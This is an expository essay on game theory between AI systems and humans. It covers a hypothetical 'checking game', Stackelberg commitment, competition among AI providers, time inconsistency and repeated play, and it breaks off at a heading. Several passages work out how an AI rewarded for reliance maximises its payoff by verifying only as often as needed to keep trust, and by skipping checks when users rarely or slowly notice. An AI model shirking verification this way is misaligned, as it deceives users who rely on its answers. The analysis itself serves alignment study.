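# Committed and uncommitted AI in games with humans, and the human who learns how the AI behaves

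## The question and a small game to study it

When a person uses an AI system repeatedly, the best way for each to behave depends on how the other behaves. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI to summarise court decisions can read the decisions herself or rely on the summaries, and which is better for her depends on how careful the AI is. How careful the AI should be to best meet the objective its developer has given it depends in turn on whether she reads the decisions anyway. An old result in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, is that the outcome in such situations can change completely if one side fixes its behaviour in advance and the other side knows it.

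AI systems make that result practically interesting. A developer can fix a system's behaviour, test it, and leave it unchanged for months, but can also update it overnight or build it to adjust to each user. The user rarely knows the rule behind the system's behaviour and has to learn it from experience. This raises the question of what each side gains or loses when the AI's behaviour is fixed and known, and the harder question of what happens while the human is still learning that behaviour.

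### The checking game

In the checking game, an AI answers a question and a human has to act on the answer. Before replying, the AI either verifies its answer, say by repeating a calculation or looking up a source, or skips verification. The human either checks the answer independently or relies on it, and has to choose without seeing whether the AI verified. The AI and the human are the players, and the things each can do are their actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The AI's payoff represents the objective that training or an operator has given it, and need not stand for any feeling or wish. Saying that the AI "prefers" an outcome means only that its payoff there is higher.

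The table gives the AI's payoff first and the human's second. The numbers are hypothetical, chosen for easy arithmetic, and don't come from a published study.

| | Human checks | Human relies |
|---|---|---|
| **AI skips verification** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **AI verifies** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The AI gets 2 if it gives an unverified answer and the human checks it. Verifying lowers the AI's payoff by 1, perhaps because it takes computing time, and the human's reliance raises it by 2. The human gets 1 if she checks, whether or not the AI verified, because she ends up with a sound answer but has spent effort on it. If she relies on a verified answer, she gets 3 because she has a sound answer without the effort. If she relies on an unverified answer, she gets 0.

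An important assumption behind these numbers is that the AI gains as much from reliance on an unverified answer as on a verified one. That would fit a system whose objective counts how often people use its answers, or one whose errors are found too late to affect its score, but it would not fit every system.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve by trial and error; game theorists say "strategy". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a dictionary of the two fields' vocabularies, matches the two terms. In a single round of the checking game, the AI has two policies that involve no chance: always verify and always skip. It also has random policies, which game theorists call mixed, where it verifies with some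 probability *p* and skips otherwise. Over many rounds, a policy can also make the current action depend on what happened earlier.

The value of a random policy is its expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the AI verifies a quarter of the time and the human relies, the AI's expected payoff is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 4 = 3.75 and the human's is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 0 = 0.75.

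A best response is the action or policy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The human in the last example is not playing a best response, since checking would have given her 1. Against an AI that verifies with probability *p*, relying gives her 3*p* on average and checking gives her 1. Her best response is to rely when *p* is above one third and to check when it is below, and at exactly one third the two are equally good. Relying can therefore be her best response even if the AI verifies less than half the time.

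The AI's side looks different. Let the human rely with probability *q*. Then

- skipping gives the AI 2(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 2 + 2*q*;
- verifying gives it 1(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 1 + 2*q*.

Skipping is better for the AI by 1, whatever *q* is. This makes skipping strictly dominant, meaning that it does better than every alternative no matter what the other player does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. John Nash defined it in 1950, and *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default solution concept of game theory. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual argument for using it to predict play. If everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the forecast would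 be wrong. When a game has only one equilibrium, it is the only prediction that rational players could all share.

The checking game has only one equilibrium. In it, the AI always skips, because verifying with any positive probability would lower its payoff. The human's best response is to check, which gives the human a payoff of 1 instead of 0 and leaves the AI with 2.

Both players would prefer verify and rely, which gives each of them 3, but it is not an equilibrium because the AI gets 4 by skipping when the human relies. Relying would be in the human's own interest if she were sure that the AI verified, so the problem comes entirely from the AI's incentive to skip. That incentive depends on the earlier assumption that the AI gains something extra when the human relies on an unverified answer. Without that gain, the AI's payoff for skip and rely would be 2 instead of 4, and verify and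 rely would also be an equilibrium.

### Commitment

Now suppose that the developer builds the AI so that every answer passes through verification, that nobody can switch this off, and that the human knows it. She then chooses between 1 for checking and 3 for relying, and relies. The AI's payoff rises from 2 to 3, although it has lost nothing but the use of its dominant action. This is a commitment: a policy fixed in advance, which its owner cannot revise afterwards and which the other player knows. The player who commits is the leader, the one who responds is the follower, and the two together play a Stackelberg game. (Committing to a suitable random policy would pay the AI more still.)

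Both parts of the definition matter. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates them with a standard two-by-two game in which the leader's payoffs are the AI's payoffs here minus 1, so the leader has the same incentives. A leader who could go back on the commitment would have reason to do so, and a follower who does not see the commitment cannot respond to it. Merely announcing an intention achieves nothing. In the checking game, an AI that says it will verify still gains 1 by skipping, whether or not the human believes it. The human can work this out, so she checks as before.

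The name comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose *Market Structure and Equilibrium* appeared in German in 1934 and in English translation in 2011. The book covers duopoly, a market with two sellers, which the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed in 1838. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each unit earns its seller 12 minus the total number of units the two firms produce. If the firms choose their quantities at the same time, as in Cournot's model, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit to a quantity first, its best choice is 6. The other firm's best response is 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn 20.25 if it could cut back to 4.5. But a follower who foresaw that cut would not have settled on 3, so the leader profits because it cannot cut back. The leader's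 commitment hurts the follower here, while the AI's commitment helps the human in the checking game, so whether commitment helps or hurts the follower depends on the payoffs.

Von Stackelberg's leader is a firm in a particular kind of market. The American economist Thomas Schelling turned commitment into a general idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example from a later edition, Schelling (1980), a buyer makes a single final offer and will pay an extreme penalty if he ever amends it. Ordinary haggling has no definite end point, but the penalty turns it into a game of two moves, in which the seller can only take the price or forgo the sale. Schelling calls this a strategic move, in which a player changes what the partner expects and so "constrains the partner's choice by constraining one's own behavior". He treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. Talk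 alone usually lacks this power, because the speaker loses nothing by talking and keeps every option open.

Schelling also explains why a player might want to be predictable. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can only be hurt by having its plan known, so good play often means being hard to guess. Many other games mix conflict with common interest, and in those it can help a player if the other side knows how it will behave and counts on it. The checking game is one of these. The players disagree about skip and rely, which is the AI's best outcome and the human's worst, but both prefer verify and rely to the equilibrium. An AI that does verify therefore has reason to want the human to know it.

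Myerson traces much of later game theory to this work. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to make Nash's concept the field's standard tool, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

### The helper-AI paper and the cases it left open

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) applies the leader-follower model to an AI that assists a human. Its motivating example is a car in which the human driver can override the AI driver. The two share a goal, but the human may misjudge the risks and override the AI when she should not. The AI leads by committing to a policy at the start, and the human plays a best response according to her own, possibly mistaken, view of the world.

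That assumption is demanding, because the human has to know the AI's policy and work out the best reply to it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues concede that she may not plan this way, but they defend the model as a picture of "the endpoint of an adaptive process", in which she has already adjusted to the AI. They do not model the process itself. The extensions listed in their conclusion include a setting in which the human is learning to respond to the AI's actions and one without commitment.

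These two extensions are easy to confuse because commitment requires both that the AI is bound and that the human knows what it is bound to. Real systems can meet one condition and fail the other. If an AI has verified every answer for a year but its users have no way of telling, its steady behaviour has given them no reason to rely on it. If the users know exactly how the AI behaves today but the operator is free to change it tomorrow, the AI is still not committed.

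It also matters whether the AI's behaviour responds to the human's. In the simplest case, a fixed AI verifies with the same probability in every round. An adaptive AI responds to what the human does, for instance by verifying after rounds in which she checked and skipping verification after rounds in which she relied on the AI. An adaptive AI can also be committed, if its developer has locked in the rule of response and made it known. Schelling drew a related distinction between an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, and a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. The human can treat each round separately if the AI is fixed, but if it is adaptive, her choice in one round affects how much it verifies in later ones.

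The human may be informed or learning. An informed human knows the AI's policy but not necessarily its every action. For example, she may know that the AI verifies half of its answers without knowing whether it verified the one in front of her. A learning human starts without knowing the policy and changes her behaviour as she gains experience of it. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner faces an ordinary, stable decision problem when the other agents in its environment keep their behaviour fixed, but not when they are learning too. If the AI's policy is fixed, a learning human can in principle gather evidence until she knows how often it verifies. If the AI is adjusting to her at the same time, it may have changed since she gathered her evidence. Finding the equilibrium of the game is not enough to determine how the two will behave in the long run, since Nash equilibria, as Milionis and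 colleagues argue, describe players' possible long-run behaviour only incompletely.

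## What commitment gives the leader, and what it leaves the follower

In the checking game, the AI earns 3 by committing to verify every answer and 3.1 by committing to verify nine in ten. With the second commitment, the human still relies on every answer, because relying gives her 2.7 on average and checking gives her 1, and the AI earns more because it does less verifying. A leader's best commitment depends on how the follower responds to each possible commitment, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is the standard way to work it out.

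### The definition and the rule for ties

The leader chooses a policy *x* and the follower a policy *y*, which give them expected payoffs *U*(*x*, *y*) and *V*(*x*, *y*) respectively. BR(*x*) is the set of the follower's best responses to *x*. The leader predicts the follower's response to each *x* and commits to the policy that gives the leader the highest expected payoff. The leader's maximisation problem therefore contains the follower's.

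The follower may have several best responses to the same commitment. They are equally good for her but not necessarily for the leader, so the definition needs a rule for ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader's payoff is

max over *x* of [ max over *y* in BR(*x*) of *U*(*x*, *y*) ].

In the weak version she breaks ties against the leader, so the inner maximum becomes a minimum:

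sup over *x* of [ min over *y* in BR(*x*) of *U*(*x*, *y*) ].

Here "sup" stands for supremum, a value the leader can get as close to as it likes, even if no policy reaches it. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) observe in *Pure or Unstable* that the strong version has become dominant in algorithmic game theory, partly because it is easier to compute. The leader's commitment value is its payoff in the strong equilibrium when it can also choose random policies.

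### Acting first and committing to probabilities

A leader can commit to a single action by taking it first, where the follower can see it. Committing to a random policy is harder, because the follower has to know the probabilities without seeing which action the leader has drawn. Conitzer points out that this differs from drawing an action at random and then openly committing to it. The follower then sees the drawn action and responds to it, so the randomness gains the leader nothing.

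The checking game shows how much the AI's payoff depends on hiding the draw. Suppose a reliable mark identifies every answer the AI has verified. The human relies on the marked answers and checks the others. If the AI verifies with probability *p*, it now earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. This is highest when the AI always verifies, in which case the AI and the human each get 3.

In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) describe two situations as natural and common. In the first, followers observe the leader's specific action before they choose. In the second, they observe only the leader's long-run distribution over actions. An AI is in the second situation if its users know how often it verifies its answers but not whether it verified the one in front of them.

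In some games, openly committing to a single action harms the leader. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who openly commits to heads loses for certain. A player who commits to tossing the coin wins half the time, the same as in the equilibrium without commitment. Security agencies use the same idea. Bulinski and colleagues list systems that plan randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport, for US air marshals and for the US Coast Guard. An attacker who watches for weeks may learn how often guards visit each place, but not where they will be on a given night.

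### The best commitment in the checking game

Now suppose the AI commits to verifying with probability *p*, and the answers carry no mark. As before, the human relies if 3*p* is greater than 1 and checks if it is less. The AI earns 4 − *p* if she relies and 2 − *p* if she checks. The table shows some of the possibilities.

| Probability of verifying | Human's response | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
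|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | checks | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | checks | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1/3 | relies (strong rule) | 11/3, about 3.67 | 1 |
| 1/3 | checks (weak rule) | 5/3, about 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | relies | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | relies | 3 | 3 |

Verification lowers the AI's payoff, and the AI's only reason to verify is to make the human rely. It therefore does best with the smallest probability of verifying that still makes her rely. Under the strong rule that probability is 1/3, and the AI's commitment value is 4 − 1/3 = 11/3. The human gets 1, the same as without commitment.

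Under the weak rule, the human checks when *p* is exactly 1/3, so the AI has to verify slightly more often than that. It earns 3.66 at *p* = 0.34 and 3.666 at *p* = 0.334. The AI can always earn slightly more by moving *p* closer to 1/3, so it can approach 11/3 but never reach it.

### Finding the best commitment by linear programming

For larger games, *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, published by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2006, gives an exact method for finding the leader's best policy. It works directly on the payoff table and solves one small problem for each action of the follower. Searching a grid of probabilities could miss the best policy if it lies between grid points, and such grids grow very quickly. With ten actions and probabilities in whole per cents, the leader would have more than four trillion policies to try.

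Pick a follower action *b*. Among all the leader's policies to which *b* is a best response, find the one that pays the leader most, supposing that the follower does choose *b*. If *x*(*a*) is the probability of the leader's action *a*, the problem is to

- maximise the sum over *a* of *x*(*a*) *U*(*a*, *b*),
- subject to the sum over *a* of *x*(*a*) *V*(*a*, *b*) being at least the sum over *a* of *x*(*a*) *V*(*a*, *b′*), for every other follower action *b′*,
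- with all the *x*(*a*) at least zero and adding up to 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The leader's optimal commitment is found by solving one such program for each follower action and choosing the solution that is best for the leader. If no leader policy makes *b* a best response, the program for *b* has no solution. The method can ignore random follower policies because any random best response is a mixture of actions that are each best responses, and at least one of those actions is at least as good for the leader as the mixture.

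The checking game needs two programs:

- **For relying**, maximise 4 − *p* subject to 3*p* ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1. The solution is *p* = 1/3, with value 11/3.
- **For checking**, maximise 2 − *p* subject to 1 ≥ 3*p* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1. The solution is *p* = 0, with value 2.

The first value is larger, so the AI should commit to verifying one answer in three. The program for checking gives the same outcome as without commitment, in which the AI always skips verification.

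Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the game. Nobody knows an algorithm with that guarantee for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and the complexity results that Conitzer reviews suggest that one is unlikely to exist. In this respect, finding the best commitment for a leader is easier than finding an equilibrium between two players who choose at the same time.

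Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe an extension of the method in which the leader can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Each program gains one variable, the follower's expected payment. Suppose the AI's operator promises the human an expected payment *t* for relying, and that any payment lowers the AI's payoff by as much as it raises the human's. The program for relying then maximises 4 − *p* − *t* subject to 3*p* + *t* ≥ 1. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and raises a relying human's by 3, while a payment of 1 lowers the AI's payoff by the same amount but raises hers by only 1, so the best payment is zero. Payments can help in other games, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one where the leader gets a positive payoff only by committing to both a random policy and a payment.

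### Why the leader never does worse than in equilibrium

The AI's gain in the checking game is an instance of a general result. In any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, the follower's strategy *y*\* is a best response to the leader's strategy *x*\*. If the leader commits to *x*\*, *y*\* is still a best response, so a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will choose *y*\* or another best response that gives the leader at least as much. Committing to *x*\* therefore gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff. Since this holds for every Nash equilibrium, the leader's best commitment gives it at least as much as its favourite equilibrium.

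von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a fuller version, which also covers games where ties make a lasting difference. Their comparison includes correlated equilibria too, in which the players condition their actions on signals from a common source. As a set, the leader's possible payoffs under commitment are at least as high as its payoffs in either kind of equilibrium.

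The short proof assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Suppose the human in the checking game gets 1 in all four cells, so she is indifferent between her actions. Skip and rely is then an equilibrium without commitment, and the AI earns 4 in it. If the AI commits and the human breaks every tie against it, she always checks, and the AI earns at most 2. Such games are unusual. If a game's payoffs have no special coincidences, the leader can get almost its full commitment value even under the weak rule, by moving slightly away from the tie as in the original checking game.

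The proof also requires the follower to choose an exact best response to the leader's actual policy. A human who checks out of habit may not do this, and neither may one who has misjudged how often the AI verifies. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the commitment that is ideal when the follower knows the leader's policy can be far from ideal when the follower has seen only finitely many actions. Finally, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to find its best commitment. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that this gives the follower a reason to misreport them.

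The theorem leaves open when commitment makes the leader strictly better off. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives a partial answer for two-player games without coincidental ties. If the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that the leader would gain by deviating from its action, given the follower's response. It could then commit to playing the better action with some very small probability. The follower strictly prefers her response, so she would not change it, and the leader's payoff would rise. The original commitment was therefore not its best. "Always verify" is not the AI's best commitment for the same reason, because the AI can occasionally skip verification without losing the human's reliance. A leader that can do better by committing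 than in any Nash equilibrium must therefore randomise to get the most out of commitment.

### Why the best random commitment is fragile

At *p* = 1/3, the human is indifferent between relying and checking. If she checks, the AI earns 5/3, less than the 2 it would have earned without commitment. A theoretically optimal policy could therefore leave the AI worse off.

Bulinski and colleagues ask how often a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a single action or a policy that randomizes over actions and gives an unstable equilibrium. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a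 best commitment to a single action gives a stable equilibrium with probability one.

In the checking game, the AI's possible policies form a line from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. The human checks on one side of 1/3 and relies on the other. On each side, the AI's payoff is a straight line, so it is highest at an end, which means at 0, 1/3 or 1. The policies at 0 and 1 are single actions, and at 1/3 the human is indifferent. With more actions, the line becomes a shape with more dimensions, but the best policy is still at a corner of some region. A corner that is not a single action lies where two responses are equally good for the follower. Outside zero-sum games, those two responses would give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence. In zero-sum games, responses that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader, which is why the coin toss in matching pennies is safe.

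Combined with the 2016 result on single actions, this implies that in almost every game where commitment gives the leader more than its Nash equilibria do, the leader's best commitment is random and therefore unstable.

The loss from an unfavourable tie need not be small. In the checking game it is 11/3 − 5/3 = 2. For leader payoffs drawn evenly between −*W* and *W*, Bulinski and colleagues show that the chance that the best commitment is random and the loss is at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*. This does not make large losses likely in every game, since in many games the best commitment is a single action. But if the best commitment is random, the leader should not count on the loss being negligible.

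Commitment still benefits the AI, because it can leave itself a margin of safety. Suppose the human may choose any response within δ of her best, and the AI prepares for the one that hurts it most. The solution to this problem is called a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. To rule out checking, the AI now needs 3*p* − 1 to be greater than δ, and it can earn almost 11/3 − δ/3. With δ = 1/2, it verifies slightly more than half the time and earns just under 3.5. It gives up about 1/6 to protect itself against a loss of 2, which is worthwhile if there is any real doubt about how the human responds. Bulinski and colleagues recommend such cautious criteria wherever ties are hard to rule out, but warn that the robust methods do not scale to large games.

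### What the follower gets

The never-worse theorem applies only to the leader, which here is the AI. In the checking game, the human gains if the AI commits to verifying every answer, but not if it commits to verifying one in three. Moving from the first policy (*p* = 1) to the second (*p* = 1/3) raises the AI's payoff by 2/3 and lowers the human's by 2.

The leader's commitment cannot hurt the follower in this game, because the follower can always check and get 1, which is all she gets without commitment. More generally, a follower who knows the leader's policy and responds optimally always gets at least the amount she can guarantee herself whatever the leader does. If she gets more than that without commitment, commitment could leave her worse off.

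A second hypothetical game shows how she can lose it. The AI either keeps a record of its working or discards it, and the human either checks the answer or relies on it. Checking is quick with the record but too laborious to be worthwhile without it, and she finds out whether there is a record only after she starts checking. Discarding the record lowers the AI's payoff by 1, perhaps because the record would have helped with later tasks.

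| | Human checks | Human relies |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the record** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **AI discards the record** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The AI's payoffs are the same as in the checking game in every cell. Without commitment, the AI keeps the record, the human checks, and each gets 2. If the AI commits to discarding the record half the time, checking gives the human an average of 1, the same as relying, so under the strong rule she relies. The AI then earns 3.5 and the human gets 1, half of what she gets without commitment. The AI wins her reliance here by making checking worse for her, whereas in the checking game it does so by making relying better.

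*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the follower to receive a lower payoff than in any Nash equilibrium. It also includes a case at the opposite extreme, the Traveler's Dilemma. In the usual form of this game, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 in compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the higher. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium has both claiming 2. If one traveller can commit as leader, the leader's best commitment gives both the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together.

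The human's payoff also depends on what the developer maximises when choosing the commitment. The value of 11/3 assumes that the developer maximises the AI's payoff alone. A developer might instead maximise the AI's payoff plus λ times the human's. When the human relies, this sum is 4 − *p* + 3λ*p*, which rises with *p* if λ is greater than 1/3, so the developer then commits the AI to verifying every answer. A fairly modest weight on the human's payoff is enough here to move her from the worst result of commitment to the best.

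Doubt about the human's response has a similar but weaker effect. If the AI could predict her perfectly and count on her to break ties in its favour, her payoff would be 1. The safety margin that leads the AI to verify half the time raises her payoff to 1.5.

### Several AI leaders at once

A human who can choose among several AIs may be in a stronger position than one who faces a single AI. The results for a single leader may not apply here, since von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Each AI would also be responding to the others' commitments.

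Competition for users can lead AIs in the checking game to always verify. Suppose two developers each commit an AI to a probability of verifying. The human knows both probabilities and uses the AI that verifies more often, choosing at random if they are equal. An AI she does not use earns 2. If both verify one answer in three, each earns 11/3 half the time and 2 otherwise, about 2.83 on average. If one verified 34% of the time instead, the human would certainly use it, and it would earn 3.66. The other developer would then have reason to choose a higher probability, and the process stops only when both AIs always verify, which gives the human 3.

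Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a form of competition that doesn't depend on winning users. In their model, several AI providers commit at the same time to rules for conversing with a user. Each provider cares about what she does after the conversation, and they may want different things. She knows all the rules, talks to the AIs, and then takes the best action for her given what she has learned. The providers' commitments form a Nash equilibrium, and the user is the follower of every provider.

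The central assumption is that a weighted sum of the providers' payoff functions, with non-negative weights and a constant added, comes close to the user's own payoff function. No single provider has to share the user's goals, as long as the providers' biases cancel out. In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical AIs that each favour one manufacturer's drugs. Manufacturers gain sales at each other's expense, so if all of them take part, the average of the AIs' objectives is the doctor's own.

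Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with what she would get from one perfectly aligned AI, whose conversation rule is the best possible for her. They prove three results under versions of this assumption:

- Suppose that a conversation with one AI could teach the user her best action, given everything that she and the AIs know. Then she does about as well in every equilibrium as with the perfectly aligned AI.
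- A user who is not strategic, and who chooses better actions more often but not always, still does nearly as well, provided that an aligned AI could teach her roughly what each action is worth.
- If the user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about how information is distributed.

The argument for the first result is by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user did clearly worse than she could. Any one provider could then switch to a conversation rule that leads her to her best action. This would raise her payoff, and with it the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider would gain. That provider would have reason to switch, so the original situation could not have been an equilibrium.

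Collina and colleagues also test how easily the assumption is met. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt plays the human and judges 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rephrasings of the prompt serve as imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of these AIs matches the "human" judgements substantially better than any single AI does. A test with film ratings gives a similar result. These conditions are favourable because rephrasings of one prompt probably scatter around the original, so their errors can cancel. A third test is more demanding because it combines the answers of existing language models to match the survey answers of real people. The combination again outperforms any single model.

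The assumption fails if all the providers share a bias. Suppose every AI on the market has the payoffs of the checking game, so each gains 1 and the human loses 3 when she relies on an unverified answer instead of a verified one. A weighted sum of gains cannot be a loss if the weights are non-negative, so adding more such AIs does not help. The race between the two developers above still protects her, but only because they lose something when she goes elsewhere.

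How well users do also depends on whether providers can treat them differently. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different preferences. If each provider can commit to a separate policy for each user, a weak condition on the market ensures that every user does about as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model common to all. If each provider must offer everyone the same anonymous policy, that condition also permits equilibria in which the AIs tell users nothing useful. Collina and colleagues then need a stronger condition to guarantee each user her best payoff.

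## Play without commitment

A developer may tell users that its AI verifies every answer, while keeping the power to change the system at any time. As noted earlier, such a promise leaves the human in the checking game checking as before. The argument has three steps:

1. The AI can choose again once the human has decided to rely.
2. At that point, skipping gives it 4 and verifying gives it 3. The promise changes neither number.
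3. The human foresees this before she decides, so she checks.

The AI's best commitment is to verify one answer in three, but a promise to do so fails for the same reason. If the human relied on the AI, the AI would earn 11/3 by keeping the promise and 4 by never verifying.

The argument needs all three steps. If the AI could not choose again, it would be committed. If an operator deducted more than 1 from the AI's payoff for every unverified answer, the AI would always do better by verifying than by skipping, and the human could rely on it without any promise. If the human failed to foresee the AI's choice, she would rely on it and get 0 while the AI got 4, at least until she learned from experience to check.

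### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but whoever made it would later do better to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best economic policy is often time-inconsistent. One of its examples is a flood plain on which it would be best for nobody to build. Once houses stand there, however, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. Nobody would live on the plain if the government could rule out protection in advance, but if it can't, people build there expecting protection, and the government then provides it.

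The general argument needs only two periods. Citizens make a decision *d* in the first period, and the government chooses a policy *g* in the second. Because citizens anticipate the policy, *d* depends on *g*. A government that plans at the outset therefore counts both the direct effect of *g* on its objective and the effect that *g* has through *d*. By the second period *d* lies in the past, and only the direct effect still counts. What drops out of the calculation is

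(effect of *g* on *d*) × (effect of *d* on the objective).

The government will generally want to change its plan unless this product is zero. In the checking game, *d* is the human's decision to rely and *g* is the AI's verification. Verifying directly lowers the AI's payoff by 1 but wins reliance worth 2, so planning to verify is worthwhile before the human decides. After the human has decided, verifying can no longer affect reliance and only lowers the AI's payoff.

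Surprisingly, the problem arises even though the government in this model wants what is best for its citizens. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, stresses that it requires neither conflicting objectives nor unforeseen shocks. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future, but cannot make later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people decide today. Citizens need only some idea of how the government will react, not a perfect prediction of policy.

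Kydland and Prescott also suggest that players who do not understand the game could reach the same inferior outcome. If policymakers keep choosing the best policy for people's current behaviour, while people adjust to the policies they see, the process will probably settle on that outcome. A developer who regularly retunes an AI against its users' current behaviour could also reach it, without ever intending to break a promise. In the checking game, the data would favour skipping both while users rely on the AI and after they start to check.

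### Credible policies over time

When play has several stages, a policy can include threats about later moves, and a Nash equilibrium can rest on empty threats. Suppose again that a reliable mark shows the human which answers the AI has verified, but that the AI is not committed. The human might threaten to check every answer, marked or not. The AI then does best to skip verification, and since it skips, she does best to check, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But her threat is empty, because if a marked answer did arrive, she would get 3 by relying on it and only 1 by checking it.

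Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves that both players have seen. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' policies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the game with marks, only verify and rely is subgame perfect, and the AI needs no commitment because the human sees its action before choosing her own. Garrido-Merchán equates subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality in reinforcement learning. That principle requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever point play has reached, so a time-inconsistent plan violates it.

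Markov perfect equilibrium is more restrictive. It applies to stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. For an AI and its user, the state might be the list of unfinished tasks. *A Stochastic Game Framework for Analyzing Computational Investment Strategies in Distributed Computing* (2018) gives the usual definition, in which each player's policy selects actions based only on the current state and is a best response to the other player's policy.

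Without marks, the repeated checking game has only one state, because every round is alike. A human with a Markov policy treats the AI the same way whatever it did before, so the AI loses nothing later by skipping now. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, the AI skips and the human checks in every round. To reward or punish past behaviour, a player needs a policy that depends on it.

### A known last round

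Memory does not help if both players know when play will end. If they know that they will play 100 rounds, the AI skips and the human checks in round 100, because no later round depends on what they do. In round 99, both know that their choices will not change round 100, so the AI skips and the human checks again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. This method, called backward induction, finds the subgame perfect equilibria of games with a known end. The AI earns 200 in total and the human 100, while each would have earned 300 if the AI had verified and the human had relied in every round.

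### Open-ended play

If another round is always possible, backward induction has no last round to start from. The AI's discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff one round later counts relative to the same payoff now. It can also represent the probability of another round. Suppose the human relies on the AI until she sees it skip, then checks in every later round. Suppose also that the AI verifies until it first skips, then skips in every later round.

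An AI that always verifies earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − γ). If it skips now, it earns 4 in this round and 2 in every later one. Verifying is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, verifying is worth 30 and skipping 22. At γ = 0.4, verifying is worth 5 and skipping about 5.33.

The human's threat is credible because after a skip both players repeat the single-round equilibrium, and neither gains by doing anything else. Before any skip, she gets 3 by relying and 1 by checking. The policies are therefore subgame perfect, and the players can sustain verify and rely without commitment.

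The AI's objective determines how much the future counts. If training scores each answer by itself, γ is effectively 0, and the threat cannot influence the AI no matter how long the human intends to use it. The threat might still influence a developer who wants to keep her as a customer and controls how often the AI verifies.

The threshold of 1/2 also depends on the human noticing every skip right away. She may not, because a correct unverified answer looks just like a verified one, and an error may take months to surface. Suppose she notices each skip with probability *s*. The AI still gains 1 by skipping now, but it loses 1 in each later round only if she notices, so it verifies only if *s*γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/(1 + *s*). If she notices one skip in ten, γ has to be at least 10/11, about 0.91. If she never notices, no discount factor is high enough. Delay also raises the threshold. If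 she always finds out, but starts checking only ten rounds after the first skip, the AI can collect 4 in each of those ten rounds. It then verifies only if γ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, which means γ of at least about 0.93.

### Many equilibria

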